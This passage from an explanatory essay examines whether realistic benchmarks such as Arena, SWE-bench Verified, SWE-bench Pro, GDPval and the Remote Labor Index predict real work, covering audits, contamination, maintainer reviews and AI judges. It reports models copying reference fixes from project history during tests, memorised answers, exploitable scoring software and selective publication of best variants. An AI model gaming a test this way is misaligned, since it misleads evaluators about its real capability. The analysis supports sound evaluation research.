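| Locating proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 2.9 points |
| Detecting skin cancer | 0.44 | 0.5 points |
| Diagnosing disease in cassava leaves | 0.12 | 0.2 points |
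| Classifying land use from satellite images | 0.05 | 0.0 points |

On four of the six practical tasks, models with much higher ImageNet scores did hardly any better. The satellite image task was probably too easy, since most of the models already scored above 99%. On the diabetic eye damage task, there was room to improve, but choosing a model with a higher ImageNet score hardly helped. Entrants in a public competition on that task had done considerably better than the models in the study, using techniques such as training on extra images and combining several models.

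Fang and colleagues then checked whether results on the practical tasks had anything in common that ImageNet accuracy didn't capture. For each task, they predicted each model's result from its ImageNet accuracy, then added its average result on the other five practical tasks as a second predictor. The average improved the prediction for every task except satellite images. Supporters of realistic benchmarks need this kind of evidence, because it shows that practical tests can help predict results on another practical test better than ImageNet accuracy alone.

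The comparison with today's language models is imperfect because ImageNet is only one benchmark, and an index combining many image tests might have predicted the practical results better. The older models were also trained on much narrower data than language models are. Still, the study shows that a benchmark can rank models well for years on data like its own and be a poor guide to which model is best for a practical task.

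### Long jobs are not always harder

One way to relate a general index to real jobs is by how long the jobs take a person. Ho and colleagues' combined score closely tracked the length of the software tasks that models could complete. If longer jobs were harder for models in every field, a company could use the index to estimate the longest job a model can handle and delegate anything shorter.

On the Remote Labor Index, though, models did no worse on projects that had taken a professional longer. The Center for AI Safety tried to summarise each model by the length of project it could complete, but this fitted the results so poorly that the Center kept the automation rate as its main measure.

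This finding shows that a model's index score and the hours each job takes are not enough for a company to work out which jobs to delegate. The company needs results on similar jobs, even if the best model on those jobs also ranks first in the index. Because the finding comes from comparing projects with one another, it does not show that a general index ranks models in the wrong order.

Two tests can be perfectly correlated, and so rank models in the same order, while their scores differ widely. If every model scored exactly one-tenth as much on a realistic benchmark as on an exam, a model with 90% on the exam would fail 91% of the job-like tasks, and only the realistic benchmark would show this.

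### Tests that predict other tests

Nearly all of this evidence on language models compares one proxy with another. The economic benchmarks in Zhu's study don't measure how well models did in actual jobs. Human experts judged the models' work in the original GDPval, but the leaderboard uses GDPval-AA, where language models judge it. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, Artificial Analysis replaced its single model judge with a rotating panel of three on 15 June 2026, three weeks before the date of Zhu's data. A panel reduces the influence of any one judge's preferences, but not of preferences that all three share.

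Model judges could make the correlation between GDPval and the other benchmarks too high or too low. If they reward a polished style that the most capable models happen to have, GDPval will correlate more strongly with a general index than it would under expert judges. If their decisions are erratic, the correlation will be weaker. Zhu's data cannot show which effect is larger.

The customer-service benchmarks have a similar weakness, because a language model plays the customer. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an experiment with shopping tasks from an earlier benchmark in the same family. Agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulated customers also led to overstated agent performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated performance on hard ones.

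An index and a realistic benchmark can agree with each other while both fail to measure something important. In the Oxford medical trial, exam questions and simulated patients were both poor predictors of how real people would do with a chatbot, and a strong correlation between the two would not have made either a better predictor.

The distinction between an index and a realistic benchmark is also becoming less clear. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives "knowledge work" a weight of 25% in version 5.0.1 of the index. Most of that weight comes from AA-Briefcase, in which agents work on tasks from business projects with thousands of files. This should make the index more relevant to office work, but researchers who want to know what a realistic benchmark adds will first have to remove such tests from the index, so that they aren't partly comparing realistic benchmarks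 with themselves.

### A study that could settle the question

A better study would take many models released within a few months of each other and give each one both exam-like and realistic tests. It would then randomly assign the models to real work and record an outcome other than test scores, such as the share of results that customers accepted without knowing which model had produced them. Realistic benchmarks would add useful information if, between two models with similar exam scores, the one with the higher realistic score usually did better at the work.

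Such a study would have to be large. Suppose exam scores account for 36% of the differences between models in accepted work, and adding a realistic benchmark raises this to 46%. The study would need about 45 models to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. If it collected 600 pieces of work per model, the same as the number of responses per model in the Oxford trial, it would need 27,000 in total.

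A company that already sends similar requests to several models could collect this evidence more cheaply. It would have to assign the requests at random, because giving the hardest work to the model it trusts most would make that model look worse than it is. It would also need to repeat the comparison for different kinds of work, since a benchmark of banking tasks might predict success in banking but not in designing a ring.

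## Whether realistic benchmarks are harder to game

Even a benchmark that predicts success at work may stop doing so once developers try to raise their models' scores on it. Gaming a benchmark means raising a model's score without making the model correspondingly better at the work. People who favour realistic benchmarks have good reason to expect them to be harder to game. Practising for a test that involves repairing real software should make a model better at repairing software, while drilling it in exam technique may make it better only at exams.

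This reasoning assumes that a model can pass only by doing the work well. Arena and SWE-bench are good places to check that assumption, because companies badly want to do well on both and both use real material. Arena's questions come from its users, and SWE-bench's tasks come from fixes programmers made to real software.

### Private testing on Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about 2 million Arena comparisons. Arena let companies test unreleased models under code names, so a company could enter many variants of a model, see how each scored and release only the best. The paper traced 27 variants tested in early 2025 to Meta and 10 to Google. Meta tested another 16 on Arena's separate image leaderboard, for a total of 43. The paper found no private tests by academic laboratories.

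Many of these researchers work at Cohere, an AI company that competes with Meta and Google on Arena, so they have a stake in the issue. But they also tried the practice themselves by entering one model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 under one name and 1,069 under the other, with four other models in between. LMArena, which operates Arena, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was only noise. That is true, but noise still helps a company that can choose to publish only the higher score.

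### What luck is worth

Suppose a company tests ten variants that are equally good. The standard error is the typical size of the error that chance adds to a score. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected value of the largest of *n* errors, measured in standard errors, is:

expected gain = ∫ *x* · *n* · φ(*x*) · Φ(*x*)<sup>*n*−1</sup> d*x*

Here φ is the bell curve and Φ(*x*) is the chance that a single error is below *x*. By this formula, publishing the best of ten equally good variants raises the expected score by about 1.54 standard errors.

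We can convert this to Arena points using the standard error. When two models are evenly matched, one percentage point of win rate corresponds to about 7 rating points on the Elo scale. After 1,000 votes, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, or about 11 rating points. After 3,000 votes, the standard error falls to about 6 rating points.

| Variants tested | Gain in standard errors | Gain after 1,000 votes | Gain after 3,000 votes |
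|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

These estimates are rough, but the last figure is close to the gain of about 11 points that LMArena found when it simulated 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. Most of the benefit comes from the first few variants, and testing 27 instead of 10 adds only about half a standard error.

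Singh and colleagues' simulation produced much larger gains, of 50 points or more, because its variants differed in quality as well as luck. LMArena replied that Singh and colleagues had chosen the amount of variation arbitrarily. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that finding a variant that really is better is not a fault, since helping people select the best model is "part of a benchmark's job".

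New votes can correct for luck. If a variant's score is 17 points too high after 1,000 votes, another 2,000 votes reduce the expected error to about 6 points (17 ÷ 3). But new votes don't correct the ranking of a variant that suits Arena's voters without being better at anything else. When Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, one scored 1,097 and the other 1,059, with nine models in between. The margins of error were wide here too, but if part of that gap is real, it will last. A company can find a variant that suits the voters by testing enough variants.

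### A model made for the voters

Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 is the best-known example. Meta's announcement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), attributed the Arena score of 1,417 to an "experimental chat version", which was different from the version people could download. In a statement that Willison also reproduced, Arena complained that Meta should have made it clearer that it had entered "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

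Yann LeCun, who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

Arena's realistic questions did not protect it from gaming. New questions rule out memorised answers, but a developer can still learn what kind of answer wins votes. Singh and colleagues tested this by training a model on varying amounts of Arena data. When they raised the share of that data from none to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks.

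LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and that a language model judges the answers, so the experiment does not show that the model would gain as much in real Arena votes. This is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but a less convincing reason to think there is no effect, since the training questions and preferences came from Arena itself.

Arena has tightened its rules since then. Its policy of 30 April, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes before it gets a place on the leaderboard. If those votes came in before the model's release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A company that wants its model listed shortly before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the model if the released version is different.

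These rules deal with the Llama 4 problem and with most of the luck. But a later version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test several variants and see the results privately, so outsiders cannot tell whether a published score comes from the only variant tested or the best of twenty. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit each company to about three variants at a time. Arena's operators see less need for this because any company may test variants. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, they also called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences.

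### SWE-bench and its two sets of tests

SWE-bench uses automatic tests to check whether a repair works, so a model can't raise its score by pleasing voters. Its tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers develop software together. Someone reports a problem, called an issue, and someone else submits a fix as a pull request, often with new tests. The project's maintainers then decide whether to merge it into their code.

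Carlos Jimenez and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *SWE-bench* (2023), collecting 2,294 such problems from 12 popular Python projects. As *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) explains, they kept only merged pull requests that had a linked issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests to confirm they failed before the fix and passed after it.

A model receives the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and has to change the code. To solve the task, the changed code must pass two sets of tests that the model does not see. One set fails on the old code and passes if the model has fixed the problem. The other set already passes on the old code and checks that the change has not broken anything else. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

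Many SWE-bench tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had programmers review 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks, with three reviewers for each. In August 2024 it released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that passed the review. AI companies soon reported scores on it with almost every new model.

A benchmark like this resists some kinds of gaming. It has no multiple-choice options to guess from, and a model that changes nothing fails every task. But unlike newly invented problems, real repairs have answers that are already public. Every fix is in its project's history, and AI companies train their models on public code.

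### What OpenAI found in February 2026

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 23 February 2026) reported that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

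The most common fault, in 35.5% of the tasks, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. One task asks for a change to a tool that draws diagrams of code. Its tests require a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution with a different function name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked things that the description left out. One mathematics task describes a single problem, but the original programmer had fixed three at once and the tests check all three. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

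These figures imply a limit on the score that a model can honestly reach:

- flawed tasks: 0.594 × 138 ≈ 82
- highest fair score: (500 − 82) ÷ 500 ≈ 84%

This assumes that nobody can solve a flawed task without inside knowledge and that the 362 tasks outside the audit are sound. The limit is not exact, because a good programmer will sometimes guess the right function name. Still, the top score of 80.9% was only about 14 tasks below the limit. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of tasks contained errors, which would have left much more room for improvement. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

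A model can exceed the limit if its training data included the answers, and OpenAI found signs of this in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` setting that the task description did not ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that the software had added this setting around version 4.1. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the rise from 74.9% to 80.9%. Memorization probably does not account for all 31, but small differences near the top of the ranking may have had little to do with programming skill.

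OpenAI then used questions from GPT-5 to test what three models had memorized: a version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model had memorized, so we cannot subtract the effect of memorization from their scores.

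*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which introduces a newer benchmark, cites a finding by Liang and colleagues that leading models reproduced SWE-bench fixes far more often than comparable code from outside the benchmark. This is evidence against the possibility that the fixes were predictable and the models worked them out again.

Contamination also affects tests that don't resemble real work. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a study of two older benchmarks made of short programming exercises, in which models did better on the exercises most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Contamination is therefore no reason to prefer exercises to real repairs, but SWE-bench's realism did not prevent it.

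### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had released in September 2025. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) describe in *SWE-Bench Pro* how they tried to avoid the earlier problems. They left out trivial repairs, and the average solution changes 107 lines of code across four files. They also gave each description a list of requirements and the names of any functions the tests expected.

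To limit contamination, Deng and colleagues divided the 1,865 tasks into three parts. The 731 public tasks come from projects with licences such as the GPL, which require people who distribute software based on the code to share their own code. The team expected these terms to discourage AI companies from using the projects as training data. Another 858 tasks from similar projects are secret, so that researchers can later check whether models have been tuned to the public ones. The last 276 come from the private code of start-ups.

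Scores on the private code were much lower. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the start-ups' tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% and 9.1%. Familiarity with public code could explain part of the drop, but the private code may also be harder to work with, and Deng and colleagues did not separate the two explanations. Either way, the public scores were misleading for a company with private code of its own, because the two models' scores were almost equal even though GPT-5 solved considerably more of the private tasks.

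Scores on the public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The 23.3% starting point somewhat exaggerates the rise, since Deng and colleagues list scores above 40% for models available in September 2025. Differences in how people ran the models probably explain part of the discrepancy.

OpenAI audited this benchmark too. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher reviewed their findings and judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the public set) to be broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 (34.1%) to be broken. In one case, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions specified a single space but the hidden test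 required two.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in the same post. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the post to 8 July 2026, four and a half months after OpenAI told other companies to switch.

By then the top score was 80.3%, higher than it should have been. Some of the broken tasks were too easy because their tests let incomplete repairs pass. The agents found about 30 such tasks and the engineers about 69. That leaves 170 to 180 tasks on which a correct repair might fail, so the highest fair score was roughly 75% to 77%. Lucky guesses may explain some of the excess, but there was also good evidence that models were getting answers from elsewhere.

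The Decoder reports that by mid-June, Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents because some models had copied the correct solution from a project's history. After another benchmark replaced it, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. The two benchmarks may also require somewhat different skills, but a ranking is unreliable when only some models copy solutions.

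### The repaired version

OpenAI had an interest in discrediting a test on which its agent did badly, but the benchmark's own makers later found faults on a similar scale. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that Scale AI and Reflection AI repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and discarded 89 whose faults were too serious to fix. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was to the files used in grading. The other 168 repaired tasks and the 89 discarded ones total 257, close to the 249 that OpenAI's engineers had identified, though they are not necessarily the same ones.

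Dan and colleagues also measured how much copying had affected scores. Before they blocked internet access, one leading model had copied the reference solution word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. With the code-sharing site blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The 114 lost tasks make up 15.6% of the benchmark, a bigger gap than the one between most neighbouring models on a leaderboard. Dan and colleagues also mention another team's repair of the same benchmark. After that team blocked leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures, while only 15 failures became passes.

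After the repairs, the best system, Opus 5 in Claude Code, solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks. Clearer instructions explain some of the increase. In one task, a program had to list the applications on a computer, and the hidden test required the name "Sample" where the instructions led models to write "Sample.app". No model had solved this task. After engineers added an instruction to remove the ".app" ending, all five systems in that comparison solved it.

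However, the 99.4% score may still include remembered answers. The repairs and the public code are older than the models, and Dan and colleagues state that their precautions prevent a model from looking up a fix during the test but don't rule out that it memorised the fix in training. The scores are also too close to the maximum to separate the best models. On a subset of 51 hard tasks, the systems' scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but Dan and colleagues say that even these tasks don't distinguish the top four.

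### Which protections come from realism

There are several ways to raise a score without becoming better at the work, and realism helps with only some of them.

| Way to raise the score | What protects against it | Does realism help? |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Tasks that need a long and specific answer | Usually |
| Practising on similar tasks | Tasks so close to the job that practice is useful | Yes |
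| Pleasing the grader | A grader who applies the standard of the job | Only if the grading is realistic too |
| Memorising answers | Secret or newly written tasks | No, and real public work makes it easier |
| Looking up answers during the test | Blocking access to them | No |
| Exploiting the scoring software | Scoring that the agent cannot influence | No |
| Publishing the best of many attempts | Publishing every result, or testing again | No |

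The strongest argument for realistic benchmarks is that training for them can teach a model useful skills. A developer who trains a model on thousands of software repairs to raise its SWE-bench score will probably make it better at repairing software. Training on multiple-choice questions about programming would probably help less. But the improvement may be narrow. SWE-bench Verified uses only 12 projects, so a developer could get a model to do well on those and learn little about how it would perform on others.

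Realism can make scoring harder to get right. An exam question has an answer key written for the purpose. As OpenAI points out, programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, which they have often discussed at length with colleagues. The tests are not designed to judge every possible solution from an outsider. They can also pass code that a project's maintainers would reject, a problem that METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examines. The scoring software may also be insecure. Buntz's *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (2026) reports that flaws in the scoring of eight well-known agent benchmarks allowed scores of 73% to 100% with no task solved.

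OpenAI mainly recommends having experts write new tasks in private, as it did for GDPval. Experts can base tasks on their real work without taking them from a public source, so the benchmark can be both realistic and new to every model. But this protection lasts only while the tasks stay private, and OpenAI has published some of GDPval's. Running a private test may also reveal it to developers. Singh and colleagues note that when Arena sends questions to a company's own servers, the company can collect all of them. Anyone who tests a model over the internet has to trust its owner not to keep the questions.

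### The cost of secrecy

Outsiders cannot check a secret test for faults. OpenAI could find the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro's public set because Scale AI had published that set. The 276 tasks from start-ups' private code went through much the same process, so they may have similar faults, but OpenAI's audit did not cover them. If 30% of these private tasks were impossible, GPT-5's score of 15.7% on them would mean it solved about 22% of the possible ones (15.7 ÷ 0.7).

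Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (September 2026) presented ten tasks based on code that the company had licensed from other businesses. Fable 5.1 in Claude Code scored highest, with 38.8%. In Dan and colleagues' results, the same model in the same scaffold solved 99.1% of the repaired public tasks. The gap might mean that memorization raised the public score a lot, or that private business software is much harder to change. It could also mean that some of the ten tasks are broken, as many in SWE-bench Pro were. Readers cannot tell which without seeing the tasks, and ten tasks would be very few even if all of them were sound.

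AI companies' internal benchmarks are even harder to assess. Ganhotra cites OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-5.5, which reported 73.1% on a test called "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for the previous model. The announcement included no results for other companies' models and did not describe the test's contents or how anyone had checked it. A developer that writes and runs its own test can choose to publish only its best result, much as Meta could on Arena.

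Ganhotra proposes that every published leaderboard should come with an "audit trail", and that internal benchmarks should have one too. The trail would record who reviewed the tasks, what they removed, what the tests require beyond the instructions, and how the makers limited leaks. OpenAI's audits fall short of this standard because the company published its conclusions but did not identify the tasks it had judged to be broken.

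Another compromise is to publish a sample of the tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* has 100 newly written tasks, which were checked for overlap with 93 public datasets, and keeps 76 of them private. Outsiders can examine the other 24 to judge the quality of the rest, but only roughly. If the 24 are a random sample and a careful reviewer finds no faults in them, up to about 12% of all the tasks could still be faulty. An independent auditor with access to all 100 could judge their quality much more accurately without making them public, provided that readers trust the auditor.

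## Whether the grader applies the standard of the job

A benchmark can take its tasks from real work without judging the results as people at work would. SWE-bench Verified takes its bugs from real software projects but grades each fix only by automated tests. A project's maintainer also cares whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and avoids causing problems elsewhere.

### Asking the maintainers

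In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers would accept code that passes the tests. It recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. These are three of the benchmark's 12 projects and supply 95 of its 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude 4.5 Sonnet. For each change, they decided whether to accept it or ask for revisions, gave their main reason and estimated how close it was to being acceptable.

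The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, as they normally would. METR told them that people had written some of the changes, but not which ones. They may sometimes have guessed, since AI-written code has recognisable patterns and the human fixes were already part of their projects. They also lacked some of their usual automatic checks, which don't work on old versions of the code, so METR told them that the changes had passed a set of tests. It asked them to overlook any tests missing from the changes, which made it easier for the models' changes to be accepted.

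Maintainers don't always agree with each other, or with their own past decisions. To find out how often they would accept good work, METR also gave them 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had previously accepted. This time the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore adjusted each model's result:

adjusted acceptance rate = share of the model's changes accepted ÷ 0.68

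If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate would be 50%, meaning they accepted its changes half as often as the human fixes.

The 50% equals the share of the model's changes that are truly acceptable only if maintainers reject good changes equally often whoever wrote them, and never accept bad ones. If they mistakenly accepted 10% of bad changes, an acceptance rate of 34% would mean that only about 41% of the model's changes were good ((34 − 10) ÷ (68 − 10)). The 68% baseline is also imprecise because it comes from 47 fixes. Its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the 50% estimate anywhere from 62% down to 42%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

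On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points lower than the share of changes that passed the tests, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed.

METR tried a more lenient standard, under which a change succeeded if the maintainer thought it was about 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human fixes met that standard, but the models' scores were still only about half their test scores, so fussiness about small details does not explain the result. The gap appeared in all three projects but ranged from 18.3 points in scikit-learn to 43.1 in pytest, so no single correction would convert a test score into an acceptance rate for every project.

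### Why maintainers turned the code down

Some of the rejected changes worked but were badly written or ignored the project's style. Others broke another part of the program, and some did not fix the bug even though they had passed the tests.

The mix of problems varied by model. Maintainers accepted many more changes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more that passed the tests without properly fixing the bug. They accepted only slightly more from Claude 4 Opus than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Claude 4 Opus failed the tests less often, and more of its rejected changes fell short only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly in code quality, and GPT-5's code quality was much worse than that of Anthropic's models.

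The evidence that the gap was growing is weaker. The adjusted acceptance rate rose more slowly than the test score, by 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5). When METR included only models that were state of the art at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). In scikit-learn, acceptance seemed to rise faster than the test score.

Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* argues that acceptance may have stepped up in late 2024 but had not risen since early 2025. The author hid one model's acceptance rate at a time and predicted it from the others. Assuming a constant rate gave an average squared error of 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for a single step up and 0.0129 for a steady rise. The author concludes that models had not improved at programming for over a year. Five models are far too few to support that conclusion, because a trend line drawn through four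 noisy points will often predict the fifth badly even if the trend is real. Acceptance is also all or nothing, so a model that progresses from broken code to working code in the wrong style has improved, but its acceptance rate stays the same.

### What the study leaves open

METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, while a programmer usually gets comments from a maintainer and revises the work. METR thinks better instructions would have solved many of the problems. It also says benchmarks remain useful for comparing models, but it objects to reading a score of 60% to mean that a model can fix 60% of real bugs.

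The models in the study are also old now. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Joel Becker, a METR researcher on the study, pointed out that even a tenfold gap closes quickly at the current rate of progress. Newer models may well write code that maintainers like better, but a higher test score would not be enough to show it.

A change that a project would reject may still save time. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 larger tasks from two projects and passed the tests 38% of the time (±19 points). METR staff examined 15 of the model's changes and found none that a project could accept without further work. The four that had passed the tests all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The staff estimated that bringing these four up to standard would take 26 minutes on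 average, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the tasks had taken the original programmers. These estimates are rough and cover very few changes.

Maintainers' standards may also change as AI writes more of the code. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes projects such as tldraw that no longer accept changes from outsiders, partly because AI usually wrote them. Their maintainers prefer to use their own agents. Other projects have teams of agents sort, reproduce and review the proposals before a person makes the final decision. Repeating METR's study in such a project would measure a different standard.

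### Tests that turn down good code

SWE-bench's tests also reject some correct work. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's hard tasks and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, and many of these faults caused such rejections. METR's results seem to contradict this. Its maintainers looked at 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task (3.7%) on which the tests had rejected a valid change.

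Much of the difference comes from how OpenAI chose which tasks to audit. It picked those that its model o3 had not solved consistently, and a task with faulty tests is very likely to be among them, because even a correct answer can fail them. Suppose 80 of 500 tasks are faulty, and a model solves 85% of the sound tasks and none of the faulty ones. It will fail 63 sound tasks and 80 faulty ones, so faulty tasks will make up 56% of its failures but 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, that 5% to 10% of tasks had errors, was for the whole benchmark.

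OpenAI's engineers judged whether a task's tests were fair, whereas METR's maintainers judged a particular change, which could be bad even if the tests were unfair. METR's check was also very small, and METR did not choose the 31 changes at random. Even with random selection, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

This affects the 24-point gap, because METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. The five models failed about 44% of the tasks on average. If maintainers would have accepted 19% of those failures, the adjusted acceptance rate would be about 12 points higher, which would halve the gap. METR's own correction, based on the 3.7%, made little difference. The gap is therefore probably real but could be smaller than METR estimated.

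The two kinds of error don't cancel out in any useful way. A model that scores 80% on the tests may have fixed more than 80% of the bugs, because some correct fixes failed the tests, but a maintainer might still accept far fewer than 80% of its changes.

### An AI judge for freelance work

Automatic tests can't judge an animated advertisement or a design for an engagement ring. The Center for AI Safety tested whether an AI agent could replace the people who judge work in the Remote Labor Index. The agent opened the model's and the professional's files in the appropriate programs, examined them as a client would, and decided whether a client would accept the model's work.

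The Center calibrated this judge on four older systems: Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Manus 1.6 Max. Human evaluators had accepted 3.3% of these systems' work overall, so the Center set the judge's threshold to produce about the same acceptance rate. It then used the judge with the same threshold on two newer models.

| | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older systems combined | 3.3% | About 3% |
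| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge overestimated GPT-5.5's automation rate by a factor of 2.9 and Opus 4.8's by a factor of 2.3. Other reasonable thresholds gave similar errors. But the judge ranked the systems much as humans did, with a correlation of 0.90, and correctly placed the two new models far above the rest. The 0.90 is imprecise because the experiment covered only six systems, four of which had very low scores.

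The judge did not simply repeat its old error rate on better work. If *p* is the share of projects that are good enough by human standards, the share the judge accepts is:

accepted = *t* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Here *t* is the share of good work that the judge accepts, and *f* is the share of bad work it accepts. For the older systems, *f* was at most about 3.4%, because the judge accepted so little of their work. For GPT-5.5, even if the judge accepted all of the good work, which was 6.25% of projects, the other 11.65% it accepted must have come from the 93.75% that was bad, so *f* was at least 12.4%. The judge was therefore more than three times as likely to accept a bad project from GPT-5.5 as from an older system.

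The Center's explanation is that judging the work takes the same skills as doing it. A judge has to use design and video software competently, and agents are still weak at that. In one project, the client supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking image from an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A judge can discover this only by opening the 3D file and inspecting the shapes. Older models probably failed in more obvious ways, so a threshold that worked for them was too lenient for work that only looked right.

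The way the Center ran the newer models may have increased the judge's overestimate. It added a second agent that criticised each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent kept revising until the critic was satisfied or the money ran out. Work that has satisfied one AI critic may be unusually likely to satisfy another, even if a person would reject it. The Center found that the critic improved results, but did not test whether it also increased the overestimate.

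Models may remain weak at judging. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that recent models did worse than people when METR had them score philosophical arguments. Philosophy is very different from bathroom design, but both require judgement that nobody can check against an answer key.

### How often experts agree with each other

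The human evaluators are not perfectly reliable either, so it would be unfair to expect an automatic grader to match any one of them every time. OpenAI measured both kinds of disagreement on GDPval. Patwardhan and colleagues give each verdict a value of 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. For one piece of work, the agreement between a human expert and the automatic grader is:

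agreement = 1 − |*H* − *A*|

If the expert and the automatic grader both prefer the model's work, their agreement is 1. If the expert declares a tie and the automatic grader prefers the model's work, it is 0.5. Over all the work, agreement between the automatic grader and experts averaged 65.7%. Two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

A grader that picked winners by coin toss would score 50%. The automatic grader scored 15.7 points above that and the experts 20.8, so the automatic grader achieved about three-quarters of the experts' agreement beyond chance.

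The comparison also excludes 12 of the 220 public tasks because the automatic grader could not handle them. Some required internet access or a programming language other than Python. The grader was built on GPT-5, and it agreed less well with experts when it assessed OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to other research showing that models often favour their own answers, and they do not regard the grader as a full substitute for experts.

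An agreement rate cannot show whether a grader gets the overall score right. Suppose an expert and an automatic grader each judge 100 pairs, with no ties, and disagree on 34 of them, so their agreement rate is 66%. If the automatic grader favours the model in 17 of the disagreements and the professional in the other 17, the model's score will be correct. If it favours the model in all 34, the score will be 34 points too high.

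Experts' mistakes are also easier to average out. In the first GDPval results, OpenAI ran each model three times on every task and had three experts grade each result. If one expert is too harsh and another too generous, their errors partly cancel. But an automatic grader biased toward a certain style will favor it every time, so running the grader again will not remove the bias.

### Partial credit

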